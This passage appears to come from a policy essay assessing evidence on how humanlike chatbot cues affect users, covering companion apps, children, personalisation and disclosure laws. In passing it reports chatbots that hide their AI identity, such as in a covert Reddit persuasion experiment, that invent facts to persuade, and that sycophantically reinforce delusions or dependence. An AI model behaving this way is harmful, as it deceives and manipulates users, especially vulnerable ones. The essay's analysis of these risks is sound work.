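That study randomly assigned people to use Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play games for three weeks. This design can show whether a companion chatbot affects people's social lives, but not whether its humanlike cues are responsible, because Replika differs from a game in many other ways. The four-week ChatGPT trial came closer to isolating those cues by comparing two voices with text. Its adjustment for time spent may have hidden some harm, but its results do not support the idea that cue effects grow over a month. No comparable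 trial has lasted a year.

Lonely people might respond more strongly to humanlike cues because they have more to gain from a chatbot's company. *Tool or Companion?* describes reports of emotional dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm among chatbot users, and considers vulnerable people especially at risk. These reports are a good reason to study such users, but they can't show whether a warm tone contributed, because the same chatbots also gave advice, agreed with users and were available all night.

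The evidence on children has a similar gap. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI. The psychologist Wang Zhechen told Xinhua that children and older adults are more prone to attachment because AI is always available, patient and compliant. If Wang is right, part of the attraction is that chatbots have these traits to a degree no real person does, and removing a chatbot's name or face would not change that.

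In a 2026 comparison of generations, Cohn and colleagues found that a system's voice and its use of the word "I" affected adults of every age group alike, and that the youngest adults trusted the system least. This is some evidence that these cues don't affect young people more strongly, but it can't be extended to twelve-year-olds.

Personalisation could make the biggest difference. A company can learn which tone each user responds to and adjust its chatbot to match, whereas an experiment usually gives everyone the same version. Kai Riemer told the University of Sydney that chatbots already match a user's style and tone, which makes them harder to resist. The university's account also mentions a secret experiment on the discussion site Reddit. The researchers claimed that AI bots were up to six times as persuasive as human users.

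The Reddit result can't be used to estimate the effect of personalised cues, because people didn't know they were debating with machines and the bots could make different arguments from the human users. A better test would keep the arguments the same, tell everyone that the chatbot is an AI, and compare a tone chosen for each user with one chosen at random. If the personalised tone made people follow more bad advice, the usual estimates for cues would be too low for chatbots that companies optimise in this way.

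### Reasons they could be smaller

Users may get used to the cues. The psychological benefits of skilful wording in health chatbots were smaller in more recent studies, and the 2026 near-replication on informal wording found generally smaller effects than the original. Both results have other possible explanations, but we would expect them if friendly wording were becoming ordinary. Most users can also lose interest while a few become very attached, and an average effect would then hide the people most at risk.

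Suspicion could also limit the effects. In two studies by Kleinert and colleagues, with 492 people in total, AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. Warm, personal text seems to have less effect when people know a machine wrote it. The studies measured closeness rather than compliance, and they varied the label rather than a cue such as an avatar, so they don't show how much suspicion would reduce a cue's effect on behaviour.

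People also have reason to be wary of friendliness from a company that wants something. A customer who thinks Nora is being charming to sell insurance may discount everything she says. This suspicion could grow with experience, especially if companion chatbots start recommending products, as Peter and colleagues fear.

For ordinary adults, the evidence points to small effects. For lonely people, children and users of highly personalised chatbots, there is too little evidence to move the central estimate far in either direction, so the range should be wider. An assessor might use an effect size of −0.1 to 0.5 for these groups, which at a 30% baseline means compliance between 26% and 51%. The upper figure is a hypothetical for planning and should not be cited as a finding.

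### Harms that don't depend on cue effects

Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, distinguishes AI that poses as a real person from humanlike design that influences people who know they are dealing with AI. Only the second concern depends on the effects of humanlike cues. *Benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents* (Bownds, 2025) quotes a passage from Peter and colleagues about the first concern, which warns of deception and manipulation when users can't tell AI from humans.

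A machine that passes for a person can do harm even if humanlike cues have no effect on people who know the truth. Someone might send money to a cloned voice, for example, because they believe it is their grandson. Loan purchases fell by about 80% when a chatbot said what it was, which shows how much a belief about identity can matter, at least in an unsolicited sales call. The case for requiring machines to identify themselves therefore doesn't depend on the estimated effects of faces, names or tone.

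Harm from what a chatbot tells people is separate too. Peter and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which its Claude 3 model was most persuasive when allowed to make things up. An invented fact can mislead people whether it comes from Nora or from the version with the gear icon. *Tool or Companion?* also warns that sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can reinforce delusions. A chatbot with no name and a flat style could also reinforce delusions this way.

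New York's law addresses both kinds of concern. Its bans on promoting self-harm, encouraging secrecy and producing sexual material for minors would make sense even if humanlike cues had no effect. The ban on suggesting that a chatbot has human emotions can be defended as a matter of honesty, because a company has no good basis for letting its chatbot tell a child that it missed them. A ban on cheerful wording or a first name would be harder to justify, because it would need evidence that these cues change children's behavior.
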